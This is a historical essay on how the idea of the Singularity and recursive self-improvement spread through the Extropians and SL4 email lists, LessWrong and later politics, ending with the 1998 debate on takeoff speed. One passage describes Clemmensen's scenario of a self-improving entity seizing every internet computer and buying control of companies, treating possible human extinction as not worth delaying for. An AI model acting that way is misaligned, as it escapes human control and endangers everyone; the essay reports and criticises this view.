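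He wrote that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" by whether the probabilities of these outcomes were 0 or 90 percent, which let him weigh the arguments calmly. This has some merit, because people do reason badly about questions when they can't stand one of the answers. But it also means that no argument about whether people would survive could have changed what he did. He needed a strong reason to ignore the difference between humanity almost certainly living and very probably dying. His reason, that other generations have died too, does not explain why the death of everybody should count for so little.

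Yudkowsky kept his life's work but reversed his view of what it required. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an account by someone who was on the Extropians list in the late 1990s, describes the early discussions on SL4, the email list that Yudkowsky founded for the most "shocking" future technologies. A main topic was whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would be safe if nobody took special care. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous.

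In the 1998 post, Yudkowsky also wondered about his little brother, who was growing up with *The Spike*, Damien Broderick's 1997 popular book about the Singularity. A child with that book at home could agree or disagree with the idea, but couldn't discover it on their own.

### Others who learned it from books

The Extropians member who had got the idea from Vinge was a systems architect. Yudkowsky met three things in one afternoon that this member met years apart. In his answer of August 2001, he wrote that he had been reading science fiction since he was about ten, in 1960. He had noticed many precursors of the Singularity in it, but he thought most writers had missed the computer revolution and therefore the most likely route. He read Vinge's novella "True Names" in 1980 and "immediately started thinking in those terms". He met the name in *Marooned in Realtime* when it came out in 1986.

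His plans seem not to have changed until 1995, when he got an internet connection at home, found Sandberg's website and began to think about dates. He decided that the Singularity was highly likely before 2006 and almost certain before 2015, and that only a civilisation-wide catastrophe could delay it past 2020. It was no longer "an abstract, far-future philosophical event" but something close enough to include in his own plans. In a message reintroducing himself to the list that summer, he repeated a prediction from 1996 that it would happen by 2006, which did not come true, but added that people should disregard any prediction made more than a year ahead.

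He also misremembered the date slightly. "True Names" first appeared in 1981, so he cannot have read the published story in 1980. The error doesn't affect his account, but he was a careful witness writing about a favourite author and still got the date wrong. Someone trying to remember an unrecorded thought from the same period would have had no publication date to check it against.

Later readers tended to meet the idea alongside related ones. In middle school, one LessWrong member came across Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who wants to cure ageing, and in high school they discovered transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings with technology. They then found SL4 online, but were too intimidated by the size of its archive to read much of it. The little they did read led them to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which they thought was the most intelligent writing they had seen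 since Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*.

In 2025, a student near the end of his undergraduate degree wrote in an introduction on LessWrong that his expectations were "rather orthodox". He expected human-level AI in 2029 and "a true singularity event" in 2045, both dates taken from Kurzweil. He hoped to do a master's degree in international relations with a focus on AI safety. In 2001, a member of the Extropians list had been surprised that anyone else had thought of the Singularity, but by 2025 this student could adopt the idea along with predicted dates and consider them conventional.

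### Finding the name by accident

In May 2003 the founder of a small software company joined SL4 after reading it for several years without posting. *JOIN* (2003) describes how it began with an "innocent-enough looking link" on Yahoo, labelled "What is the meaning of life?" The page it opened was not what the founder expected. The link may well have led to a long set of questions and answers by Yudkowsky, which had a similar title and argued for bringing about the Singularity.

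The founder learned the name years before offering to help, and did not describe any earlier thoughts about self-improving machines. For years they kept a "passive eye" on the subject by browsing the list's archive. Then a long paper by Yudkowsky on how a general intelligence might be organised impressed them enough that they offered to help. Their company made parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of text or code, and they proposed using these to build experimental languages in which an AI could represent what it knows.

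People can also forget how they came across the idea. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* is by someone who spent more than 20 years among people who discuss these ideas but does not recall how he ended up on the Extropians list. His best guess is that he got there from something on Slashdot, a technology news site, and he is "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved". He knows that the idea came from other people, so he has no reason to flatter himself, and he still cannot say where he first came across it. Someone who believes they thought of it alone has a harder memory task, because they have to remember that they had never come across it before.

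Other LessWrong members also arrived with unrelated interests. A 43-year-old software developer in New Zealand came for Yudkowsky's explanation of quantum physics, repeated a famous experiment at home with a laser pointer and some staples, and remained pessimistic about the Singularity. A student found the forum through the 2011 Singularity Summit's website.

In March 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, wrote unprompted about the Singularity to an email list he ran for people interested in the theory that all possible universes exist. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) told them that there was "another set of ideas out there" that they would probably find fascinating. He had been interested in the Singularity since before he started the list. One member thanked him, wrote "I may be obsolete", and promised to look into how people now thought of it.

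A newcomer to the same list had heard of the Singularity and rejected it. In April the newcomer argued that improving an intelligence is a search through a vast number of possibilities, guided by rules of thumb. Such searches usually get stuck for a long time, make quick progress for a while and get stuck again, so the newcomer saw no reason to expect runaway improvement. Another member replied by imagining people who move their minds into computers and think a million times faster. In one day they would live through about 2,700 years, and their progress would look like a runaway to everyone else.

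The newcomer agreed with all of it, writing "I hadn't until now understood what is meant" by the term. They had taken it to mean an intelligence explosion, and now took it to mean only that events would happen much faster. But the answer described minds that stay the same and run faster, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion, while the objection had been about machines that get better at improving themselves. The newcomer had accepted the term without accepting that machines would improve themselves in this way, and left open how anyone would measure an exponential increase in intelligence. A person who reports when they came to understand the Singularity may therefore be reporting when they understood a different idea.

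### Pride, company and changes of plan

None of these people said they were disappointed that Good or Vinge had reached the idea first, though Darwin was miserable at the prospect of losing his priority. The Extropians member who had reached the idea alone was surprised, and then curious about who else had. Perhaps people don't mind being second when the idea is already decades old. But the accounts may also leave out people who did mind, since they would have had less reason to join a list devoted to someone else's version of the idea.

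The closest thing to a priority dispute was over the term "seed AI". When a member of the Extropians list used it in November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) insisted that he had invented it, and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The member had seen the term on a philosophy list about eight months earlier and had taken it for a fashionable name for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers. Yudkowsky had published the term before then, but he conceded that artificial life researchers might have reinvented it "and made it mean something completely different". Like the newcomer on Dai's list, the member had known a name for some time but misunderstood what it meant.

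Several people were clearly pleased to find company, though they rarely wrote about it directly. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* comes closest to doing so. It describes the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988 and which gave the Extropians their name. Many readers found that the magazine's ideas agreed well with their own, which "had not had a name up to that point". These ideas included AI, space development, longer lives and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, so a reader could recognise most of them without having thought of a self-improving machine. The passage is also the movement's description of how people who joined it felt, so it probably leaves out readers who recognised nothing.

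Learning the name can also change what people do, even when it teaches them nothing new, because they can then look the idea up and find somewhere to offer their help. Yudkowsky says he changed his life within a minute. The software founder took years and then volunteered a particular skill. One LessWrong reader asked whether they could stop lurking and take meaningful action if they came to believe that the Singularity was real.

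The Extropians member of 2001 drew a practical lesson from people reaching the idea independently. If important ideas come mostly from the general intellectual climate, they suggested, people who want a particular future should perhaps try to influence society's views and worry less about making individuals more intelligent. Another member replied that a group of chimpanzees who wanted to become wiser would still do better to become human, wherever their ideas came from. The first member then admitted that the lesson was an afterthought, added because a message to the list should relate to the list's purpose.

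### Why nobody can count them

Of the four people whose answers to the 2001 question appear above, only the person who asked it claimed to have reached the idea independently. Their answers don't show how common this is.

These accounts all come from people who heard of the Singularity, cared enough to join a discussion or give an interview about it, and chose to describe how they reached the idea. Someone who worked it out in 1975 but found it only mildly interesting would not be among them. Some groups also chose their members. In April 1999, Yudkowsky announced a list for Singularitarians, people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. He asked strangers to send in their intended first post or a reason why he should be "begging you to join", and asked them in *LIST: Singularitarians* not to feel insulted if he turned them down.

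Even a complete survey of such a list would overstate how common it is to reach the idea independently. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 have worked it out for themselves. Half of those 100 are so struck by it that they join a list when they hear of one, while only 1 percent of the other 9,900 join. The list then has 50 members who reached the idea independently and 99 who did not. About a third of the members would truthfully report having worked it out themselves, compared with 1 percent of the population. Dai noticed something like this when he remarked on the "very strong correlation" between interest in his list's subject and interest in the Singularity.

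The accounts can also underrepresent people who reached the idea independently. Patrick Matthew found natural selection too obvious to count as a discovery, and people who feel the same about self-improving machines have little reason to join a list about them. A popular book may also send hundreds of readers to the list who had never thought of the idea before. One cannot estimate how common independent discovery is from any number of accounts without knowing how likely each kind of person is to join the list and write an account.

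Asking a random sample of the public whether they ever thought of the idea would avoid self-selection, but the answers would still depend on memory. Researchers could instead find people who have never heard of the idea and ask them what would happen if somebody built a machine better than any human at designing machines. But this question already contains most of the argument, and people who reached the idea independently also had to think of the question.

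## How email lists made the Singularity a shared name

Vinge used the word "Singularity" in print in 1983 and explained it at length in 1993. The name first became common among people who discussed the idea with one another, many of them on the Extropians email list, which began in 1991. Most of them shared the word long before they agreed on its meaning, and some never agreed on the meaning at all.

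### One word, many explanations

In October 1997 a member of the Extropians list wrote that the way others used "Singularity" confused them. They had read Vinge's essay some time before and remembered a point beyond which nobody can calculate what will happen, but nothing about the web becoming intelligent, humanity merging into a hive mind, or "Powers", which they took to be pure science fiction. Dan Clemmensen, another member, replied that the list did use the word as they remembered it, for a point beyond which some sort of superintelligence makes prediction impossible. But his own web page on the subject proposed that the web would wake up, and he considered this the most likely route.

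The confused member was right about "Powers" but had forgotten that Vinge's essay mentions computer networks that "wake up". Clemmensen explained that Vinge's work was older than the web, but did not correct the mistake. So by 1997 one reader of Vinge was learning what the word meant from another, and neither seems to have checked the essay.

Clemmensen used the word "Singularity" only out of deference to Vinge. He pointed out that the simplest equations for the process have no mathematical singularity. He preferred to compare it to pure water cooled below its freezing point, which stays liquid until a slight disturbance makes it freeze at once. He thought the web already had enough hardware for a superhuman mind, or soon would, and that the disturbance would be somebody writing the right software.

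The following September, Robin Hanson tried to organise a more careful discussion. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and 13 did. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collects their comments and Vinge's response, which led to two weeks of open debate on the Extropians list. Near the end of it, Yudkowsky (1998) retold the debate in the style of the King James Bible in *Singularity debate*. In his version, the Singularity appeared to people according to their professions, and "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it". He was joking about mathematicians and economists, but false memories of independent arrival might form in a similar way, since someone who has restated an idea in the terms of their own work may well remember it later as theirs.

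The debate did not settle the definition. In December 1998 a member who had been following the conversations asked for a straw poll on what people thought the Singularity was. Sandberg answered that everybody seemed to have their own definition, which made it hard to discuss well. He then gave Vinge's original definition as roughly the point where amplified intelligence makes development extremely fast, but left out Vinge's limit on prediction.

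In August 1999 a newcomer wrote that they heard a lot about "surviving singularity" and asked what this meant. Two people replied with predictions rather than a definition. One said that times might become too interesting for humans to survive, and that getting through would mean crossing "a sea of turmoil". Yudkowsky replied "Untrue", because he hoped the whole thing would be over before anyone had time to panic.

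Some members did not get the word from Vinge. Lyle Burkhead used it for a while after a 1988 seminar by Terence McKenna, a writer best known for his books on psychedelic drugs. Burkhead planned to found a company called Recursive Systems to create the Singularity, but by 1999 he no longer believed in it.

In a letter that the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* printed in March 2000, Yudkowsky tried to explain how the word's meaning had drifted. After Vinge borrowed it from black holes, other people tried to calculate when the Singularity would happen, for example by working out when computers would match the brain's processing power. Still others, including Yudkowsky, asked half-seriously whether intelligence would go to infinity once machines did the research. People eventually combined the two ideas and applied the word to any graph of the future that went to infinity. One such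 graph showed world population becoming infinite in 2029, though this had nothing to do with intelligence and population growth had been slowing for decades.

Yudkowsky was complaining about a column in the magazine's December 1999 issue that had defined the Singularity as the rushing pace of change. So the name had reached programmers in general by then, but with a meaning closer to Kurzweil's than to Vinge's or Good's. Its vagueness probably helped it spread, because readers could adopt it without first accepting any particular argument.

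### From believers to activists

Mark Potts, an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. So by then there were enough believers for someone to want a word for them, or at least Potts expected there would be.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, quoted an older, unattributed definition of a Singularitarian as someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. He redefined an advocate as someone who acts, and made the thing advocated the event itself rather than the idea of it, so a Singularitarian became "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". People who thought it certain but did nothing about it no longer qualified, nor did people who worked to prevent it.

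He treated activism as a matter of degree. Helping when an opportunity arose counted for 25 percent, looking for opportunities counted for 50 percent, and planning and creating them counted for 80 percent. He admitted that for many people activism might consist of waiting for something to do.

Two other requirements excluded some people. The Singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about with technology, so anyone who wanted Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist". It also had to be for everyone. Someone who wanted to be the first human mind in a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind might cause a Singularity but would not be a Singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for themselves is not a libertarian. Yudkowsky expected people to hijack the idea if it became popular, and said he was trying to keep the word clean.

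Yudkowsky was much more relaxed about what the Singularity was. He thought a Singularitarian could expect superhuman minds or merely a drastic change from faster technological progress, and that the difference should hardly affect what they did. Two months later, in a letter in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, he insisted that "Singularity" really meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence. Perhaps he saw no conflict, since he needed allies as an activist, while the letter was about the definition itself. But it meant that people could call themselves Singularitarians without agreeing on what the Singularity was.

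### The restricted list of April 1999

Yudkowsky was already using the new sense in April 1999, when he announced his list for Singularitarians. Unlike the Extropians list, it had an entrance examination. *Singularity mailing list* (den Otter, 1998) mentions two earlier offshoots of the Extropians list, one on the nature of superintelligence and one on how to prepare for and survive the Singularity.

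*LIST*, the announcement, gives three complaints about the Extropians list as the reason for starting a new one: members rarely discussed what to do now, none of those talking had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were of poor quality. Yudkowsky wanted "Internet tycoons", science fiction authors and AI researchers to join, and he openly adjusted the admission standards to supply and demand. The movement had plenty of intelligent people but little money, so he would admit any millionaire who thought they might be interested, while enthusiasts without money had to meet the strictest standards of intelligence and manners.

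Applicants who did not send a first post or an impressive link could instead answer questions about how long they had known about the Singularity, which projects interested them, what skills or resources they could offer, what they had written on the subject, and which known Singularitarians or Extropians could vouch for them. The first question implies that a person learns about the Singularity on a particular date, and it leaves out whether applicants had thought of the idea earlier. The answers would still have been useful evidence, because they would have recorded when people believed they had learned the name, in many cases only a few years after they had learned it.

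The new list was for people who were already familiar with advanced technology and good manners online. Those who broke its rules could expect "gentle referral" to the Extropians list, which was also the place to discuss ethics or whether a future was desirable in principle. People therefore learned the word "Singularity" and argued about it on the Extropians list, while members of the new list took it for granted.

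Members were to label their messages by topic. VOTE was for finding out what members thought, and Yudkowsky wanted at least 80 percent support before anyone wrote that "Singularitarians believe" something. JOIN was for new members to introduce themselves and say what they could contribute. SL4 seems to have inherited that label, because the software founder who offered parsers in 2003 titled the message JOIN. MEME was for popularising the Singularity, and its first suggested subject was concrete data about how people react to the idea.

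### The reaction data

Yudkowsky promised to post such data on "how the average Internet user reacts to the Singularity". No public copy seems to survive. The nearest thing is a poll from his website, which Yudkowsky (2000) posted to the Extropians list in May 2000 in *Compliments and Otherwise*. The poll collected visitors' reactions to his questions and answers on the meaning of life, where he argued for the Singularity.

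| Reaction | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to have read it | 114 | 30% |
| Already knew the meaning of life, and this wasn't it | 75 | 20% |
| Yawn | 57 | 15% |
| Too technical | 45 | 12% |
| Terribly depressing | 31 | 8% |
| It changed my life | 28 | 7% |
| Didn't believe a word | 16 | 4% |
| Satisfied that this is the real meaning of life | 12 | 3% |

About 41 percent of the 378 voters chose one of the three favourable answers, and only 4 percent chose complete disbelief. But the voters had read enough to reach the poll and cared enough to vote, and nobody asked them whether they had met the idea before. The second most popular answer, with 75 votes, was about the meaning of life, so we don't know what those voters thought of superhuman machines.

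The comments Yudkowsky posted with the poll are better evidence of how the name spread. One writer had typed "What is the meaning of life?" into the search engine Ask Jeeves and was delighted to find the answer neatly divided into subtopics. An online magazine found it sinister that AltaVista, another search engine, offered the same page. So by 2000 search engines were leading people to the Singularity when they were looking for something else, much as a link on Yahoo had led the software founder to it.

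In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) used the site to estimate that gaining one active supporter took a thousand or more people who finished reading. He thought an audience already used to strange ideas might produce supporters at ten times that rate. At the basic rate, the 378 voters would yield less than one supporter, although 28 of them said the page had changed their life.

### Missing messages

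The reaction data may have disappeared because the 1999 list was semi-confidential. Members were not supposed to publish its messages or even discuss the ideas with friends unless the sender had marked the message as public.

The public lists have gaps too. Two copies of the April 1999 announcement survive in archives of the Extropians list. One has the topic list and the admission questions, including Yudkowsky's question about how long applicants had known about the Singularity, but is missing the list's address. The other, a second copy of *LIST*, has the address but only the word "OR", twice, where the questions should be.

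The dates in these sources are not always reliable. The announcement's charter gives the list's starting date as Sunday, 11 March 1999, but that day was a Thursday. The intended date must have been 11 April, a Sunday. *Extropians By Subject*, an index of 1,633 messages from around August 2000, dates them from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' computer clocks were set wrong.

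Somebody also changed at least one message after it was sent. The surviving copy of a bulletin sent to SL4 in May 2004 gives Yudkowsky's institute a web address that matches the name it took in 2013, while messages from 2002 and 2010 use the old address. The change is harmless, but anyone counting words in the archive should know that its text is not always what people sent.

The early 1990s are the hardest period to study because far fewer messages from those years are easily available. The first known use of a term in the archive may therefore be years later than its first use on the list. We have Potts's definition from 1991, but little evidence of how many people used the word or whether they had read Vinge's 1983 article, his novels or neither. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Our place in history*, quoted a list member who expected people in the distant future to search the archives "for the first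 mention of some really terrific ideas" and found the thought scary.

### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky hoped to recruit programmers, writers and rich supporters in Silicon Valley first, and to approach the general public only when necessary. Ideally, television would not cover the Singularity and politicians would not interfere, but he doubted that this could last, because somebody else would spread the idea if his side did not.

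He therefore wanted magazine articles to be vague about what superhuman minds would do, so that readers could imagine whatever they were ready for. Those who wanted more could follow a link to a fuller account, and from there to the technical papers. His rule was that nobody who read the fuller account should feel they had been lied to in the first article. A reader could learn the name from an article that mentioned only benevolent helpers, and find out several pages later that the author expected machines to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule.

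Yudkowsky used a scale of "future shock levels" to judge what an audience was ready for. It ran from 0, for people at ease with ordinary modern technology, to 4, for those who could contemplate the Singularity calmly. The Foresight Institute, which promoted molecular nanotechnology, published a notice calling the scale "a key tool of memetic engineering", meaning the deliberate design of ideas so that they spread (Foresight Institute's *yudkowskys scale of future shock levels*). In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that a person's level was supposed to be what no longer shocked them, but nearly everyone used it for what fascinated them. He decided that the users had the right to change the meaning and that he should revise the document, though he conceded less over the word "Singularity".

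The SL4 list took its name from the top of the scale. It was running by 2 April 2000, when one member replied to a discussion of a *Washington Post* article. Three months later, in July 2000, Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to pay people to work on AI full time and to give supporters somewhere to send money. The new list still depended on the old one in some ways. It borrowed the Extropy Institute's server for its first live chat, in February 2002. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) warned visitors that SL4 preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics".

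Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ* sent beginners to Vinge's essay first, then to an introduction and to Yudkowsky's website, and suggested that they search the archives of the Extropians and SL4 lists before asking either list a question. Its answer to "What is the Singularity?" begins with accelerating progress, continues with an AI that designs faster and faster processors for itself, and ends with a horizon beyond which everything is different. In four paragraphs, the answer presents under one name all three of the meanings that Yudkowsky later separated.

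By 2004 the Institute was more willing to seek publicity. In *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004) announced a website to coincide with the film *I, Robot*, and asked readers to tell others because the movement "advances by word of mouth". The movement was still very small, with five regular donors giving a total of $280 a month and the two largest gifts of that spring coming to $8,200. The bulletin defined the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, without mentioning self-improvement, so someone who knew only this definition would know the name but not the idea of a machine that improves itself.

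### Kurzweil's book and the Institute's new name

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to people who would never have joined an email list. It described the Singularity as a future period of such rapid technological change that human life would be irreversibly transformed, and dated it to about 2045. Kurzweil defined a Singularitarian as anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for them personally. Potts had asked for belief and Yudkowsky for action, but Kurzweil asked only for understanding and reflection. In February 2011 *Time* magazine ran an article on Kurzweil's ideas under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

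The word also kept passing between online communities. Dai told his list about the Singularity in March 2010 because the physicist Max Tegmark had just joined the Institute's advisory board. Tegmark was one of three authors Dai had cited when he founded the list. The other two were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was already on the board, and Schmidhuber, who had spoken at the Institute's conference. Many people at the Institute had been reading Dai's list for years. Dai invited the list's members to LessWrong, where he now held most of his discussions, but warned that newcomers should know a good deal about human reasoning before posting. He linked to Wikipedia to explain "Singularitarians."

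Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, opened in 2009 with NASA's support and taught business leaders and others about fast-moving technology. In December 2012 it bought the Singularity Institute's name, web domain and annual conference. The Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the following month.

The language of its publications changed too. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), published under the new name, introduces Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". That phrase describes the work better than "the Singularity" did, because Yudkowsky had been using Vinge's word for Good's idea while most of the public was learning Kurzweil's meaning.

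### "Ban RSI"

AI companies and politicians now use the newer term, "recursive self-improvement". In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used both terms in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he described AI tools that help researchers as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

In early November 2026, US congressman Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published an estimate the day before that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's part in the research. Casar wanted a short bill against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the much broader bill he and Senator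 Bernie Sanders had introduced in September.

That bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it. It bans any system with one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. This covers far more than recursive self-improvement. A system that halves the time researchers spend on their experiments would probably count, even if the resulting AI were no better at research than the last. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can already automate such research, so the bill would ban systems now in use.

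Using a word in five senses on the Extropians list could only waste people's time, but an unclear term in a law can send somebody to prison. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that the bill has penalties of up to 20 years and little chance in the current Congress. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had thought an enforceable American ban on AI research unlikely unless the Singularity became a major public issue, which it now has, mostly under other names.

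### Which do people meet first?

Most newcomers now probably hear a name for the idea before they think of it themselves, but there is no good evidence either way. No published survey appears to have asked people which came first. Counting how often "singularity" appears in print would not settle the question, because the word is also a term in physics and mathematics. Word counts also measure what people write, not what readers had already thought of. "Recursive self-improvement" is easier to count, but a rise in its use would show only that more people had the chance to come across the phrase.

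The archives of the old lists overrepresent people who met the word before the idea. Those people asked what the Singularity was, while members who already had the idea could recognise it from context and had no reason to ask. Yudkowsky did not always introduce the idea by name. In June 1999 he guessed that no more than a tenth of scientists had heard even of transhumanism, so he could not expect most people to know the name. His favourite question left it out. It took for granted that computers become twice as powerful every year and a half, and asked what would happen once the computers themselves did the research. Someone who worked out the answer would have the idea before the name, though with a lot of help.

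The change of terms matters to anyone looking today for people who thought of a self-improving machine independently. A person can hear of the Singularity for years, know only that it is something large and imminent, and still work out the idea on their own. "Recursive self-improvement" gives most of the idea away, because anyone who understands the words knows that something improves itself repeatedly. The initials reveal nothing, so a person who has seen only "Ban RSI" could still think of the idea independently, at least until they look up what the letters stand for.

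## How people first responded to the Singularity

In the 1990s some of the people who accepted the idea thought very little time was left. Clemmensen, the Extropian who expected the web to wake up, gave the fullest version of this view in *Paths to the Singularity* (1996). He described technical progress as an exponential curve that had steepened at a few thresholds, such as the printing press and the computer. He thought crossing the next threshold would let us produce many more in rapid succession.

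Clemmensen expected a partnership between people and software to cross it. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer stored, searched and calculated. The computer would present its results as moving pictures, like those in the video game *Doom*, and the people would respond with a joystick and a microphone. He liked this route because nobody would first have to discover how minds work.

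Once the partnership was modestly more intelligent (meaning more technically creative) than the most intelligent human, it would rewrite its own software until it made the best possible use of every computer on the internet. He thought this would take "a few hours at most". It would then buy control of suitable companies and order machine tools from them. An organiser of human intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this second stage, but the new entity might need only hours. He did not try to predict what would happen after that.

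Clemmensen accepted that the result might end all human life, but thought people should not concern themselves with this. He argued that delay was futile if the final entity was going to be bad, and that if it was going to be good, delay would deny its benefits to everyone who died in the meantime. The only other reason to wait was to design a good entity, which he also thought futile, because either another group would get there first or the design would not affect whether the entity turned out good or bad. He did worry that during the few weeks of transition, people might realise their work no longer mattered and stop running the power stations.

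In 1996 Clemmensen also predicted, wrongly, that all this would happen by 2006. In *When Singularity?*, from January 2002, Smigrodzki (2002) had thought the date was Yudkowsky's, but found in the archives that Yudkowsky had said between 2008 and 2025. Clemmensen then explained that his date was "arbitrary" and a guess, but he stood by it. He wrote that if change was exponential, most people would not notice until the Singularity was nearly upon them, and that if it came like water suddenly freezing, there would be no warning at all, so on his account nothing visible in 2002 could count against the date.

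The wrong date alone would not invalidate Clemmensen's argument, but the argument had other faults. It assumed that an entity that could improve itself would do so quickly, even though the feedback loop included a human being. If human decisions take up a tenth of the partnership's time, it can never work more than ten times as fast as before, however fast the software becomes. And something modestly more creative than the best human programmer would presumably improve its software only modestly faster than that programmer could, which would take far longer than hours.

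The case against designing a good entity is even weaker. Clemmensen warned in the same paper that the first human collaborators would affect the entity profoundly, and that if they were racist or fundamentalist it might "do something weird" until it outgrew their ideas. He gave no reason why their influence had to wear off. In the 1990s a little under 1 percent of the world's people died each year, so, counting only people then alive, a year's delay for careful work would save more lives than it lost if the work made a fatal outcome just one percentage point less likely. Clemmensen needed to show that such work would have almost no effect, but he only asserted it. His point about rivals is better, since it explains why a careful group might not get its extra year.

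Yudkowsky, who had become a believer in about a minute, thought the Singularity could come quickly. In September 1998 he told the Extropians list that with computing power equal to one human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could probably build a superhuman AI within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He said he believed in it because he thought he could do it himself.

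### The symposium of 1998

Yudkowsky wrote this during the debate that Robin Hanson organised on Vinge's concept. Hanson explained on the list that discussions of the Singularity usually broke up into lists of possibilities, so nobody examined any one view for long. He hoped to prevent this by concentrating on Vinge, the person most associated with the word. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* names everyone he invited, including I. J. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Clemmensen, but none of these four was among the 13 who sent comments.

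In his replies, Vinge remarked that people usually doubted whether machines could match human minds. Most of these commenters accepted that machines could, but doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson had mostly invited people who already took the subject seriously, so their comments are a poor guide to public opinion, but the commenters considered more of the argument than most people did.

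The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a short objection. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that there always is one. A small calculation shows what he meant. The curve that reached infinity after ten years in the earlier comparison with exponential growth obeys the equation

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{y^2}{10}, \qquad y(0) = 1.$$

Now add some resistance, which hardly matters while $y$ is small but grows faster than the term that drives the growth:

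$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{y^2}{10} - \frac{y^3}{10{,}000}.$$

At $y = 1{,}000$ the two terms cancel, so $y$ can never pass that value.

| Level of $y$ | Years without resistance | Years with resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.00 | 9.02 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 9.95 |
| 900 | 9.99 | 10.08 |
| Infinity | 10 | never |

The resistance removes the singularity, but $y$ still rises 900-fold in about ten years, and anyone living through it would hardly notice the difference. With a much stronger resistance of $y^3/20$, $y$ would stop growing at 2. Whether resistance prevents such a rise therefore depends on its size, which Benford did not estimate.

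Benford was thinking of practical obstacles such as glitches, power failures and the envy of the people left behind. If a small group did take off, he thought, most of humanity would barely notice, and the group would still need to deal with everyone else to get anything physical done. Vinge expected superhuman beings to build their own infrastructure soon and stop depending on ours. In *Singularity* (1998), the quantum physicist Nielsen asked why such obstacles would cause more than temporary interruptions, and what would stop the rest of humanity from following once they were over. He did find it useful that Benford's comment separated how fast a few individuals change from how fast humanity changes, since each question needs its own argument.

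### Does intelligence feed back strongly enough?

Hanson's own comment addressed the fourth step of Good's argument, that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. He asked readers to imagine an engineer that first takes a month to make itself 1 percent smarter. If the task never gets harder, each improvement comes a little sooner than the last, and infinitely many fit into 101 months. If the task gets 1 percent harder each time, every improvement takes a month, and intelligence doubles about every 70 months without ever exploding. If it gets 2 percent harder each time, progress slows down.

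Hanson thought improvement would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Teachers start with the most valuable concepts, so each further year of school eventually adds less. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers far more capable for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up, because chips had also become harder to design.

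In *Singularity*, part of the open discussion, Hanson (1998) argued that the real dispute was about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that another billion years of technical progress could produce minds and a world that we can hardly imagine. Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machine, and very few people believed that. Hanson read Vinge as tying the rate of progress to the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and had then hardly accelerated over a century in which processors became enormously faster.

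Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, replied that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to make much difference. If their total power kept growing, it would overtake that of all human brains in a few decades. Hanson answered that even this might give an economy that doubled every two years, which would be astonishing but perhaps not what Vinge had in mind.

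Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that people would build machines as intelligent as themselves, but he doubted that these machines would quickly build better ones, because scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. A superintelligence would also have to wait for the results of experiments, find money and work with slow-moving organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved.

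In all these examples, people did the research. Better tools helped the chip designers, but nobody could use a faster chip to add a thousand more designers. A machine that could do the whole job would make that possible. So Hanson and More had good evidence that improvements get harder, but much less about what happens when the number of researchers also grows. Yudkowsky replied that positive feedback "vastly speeds things up" and tends to push things to extremes. But weak feedback dies away, and he had not shown that this feedback was strong.

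Vinge took the possibility of failure more seriously than many of his admirers. He imagined a law under which software's usefulness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a thousandfold increase in power brought one step of improvement, a millionfold increase would bring only two, and every attempt at something larger would collapse in confusion. On 15 September he ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely future, followed by one in which the Singularity never happens because people never learn to manage complexity.

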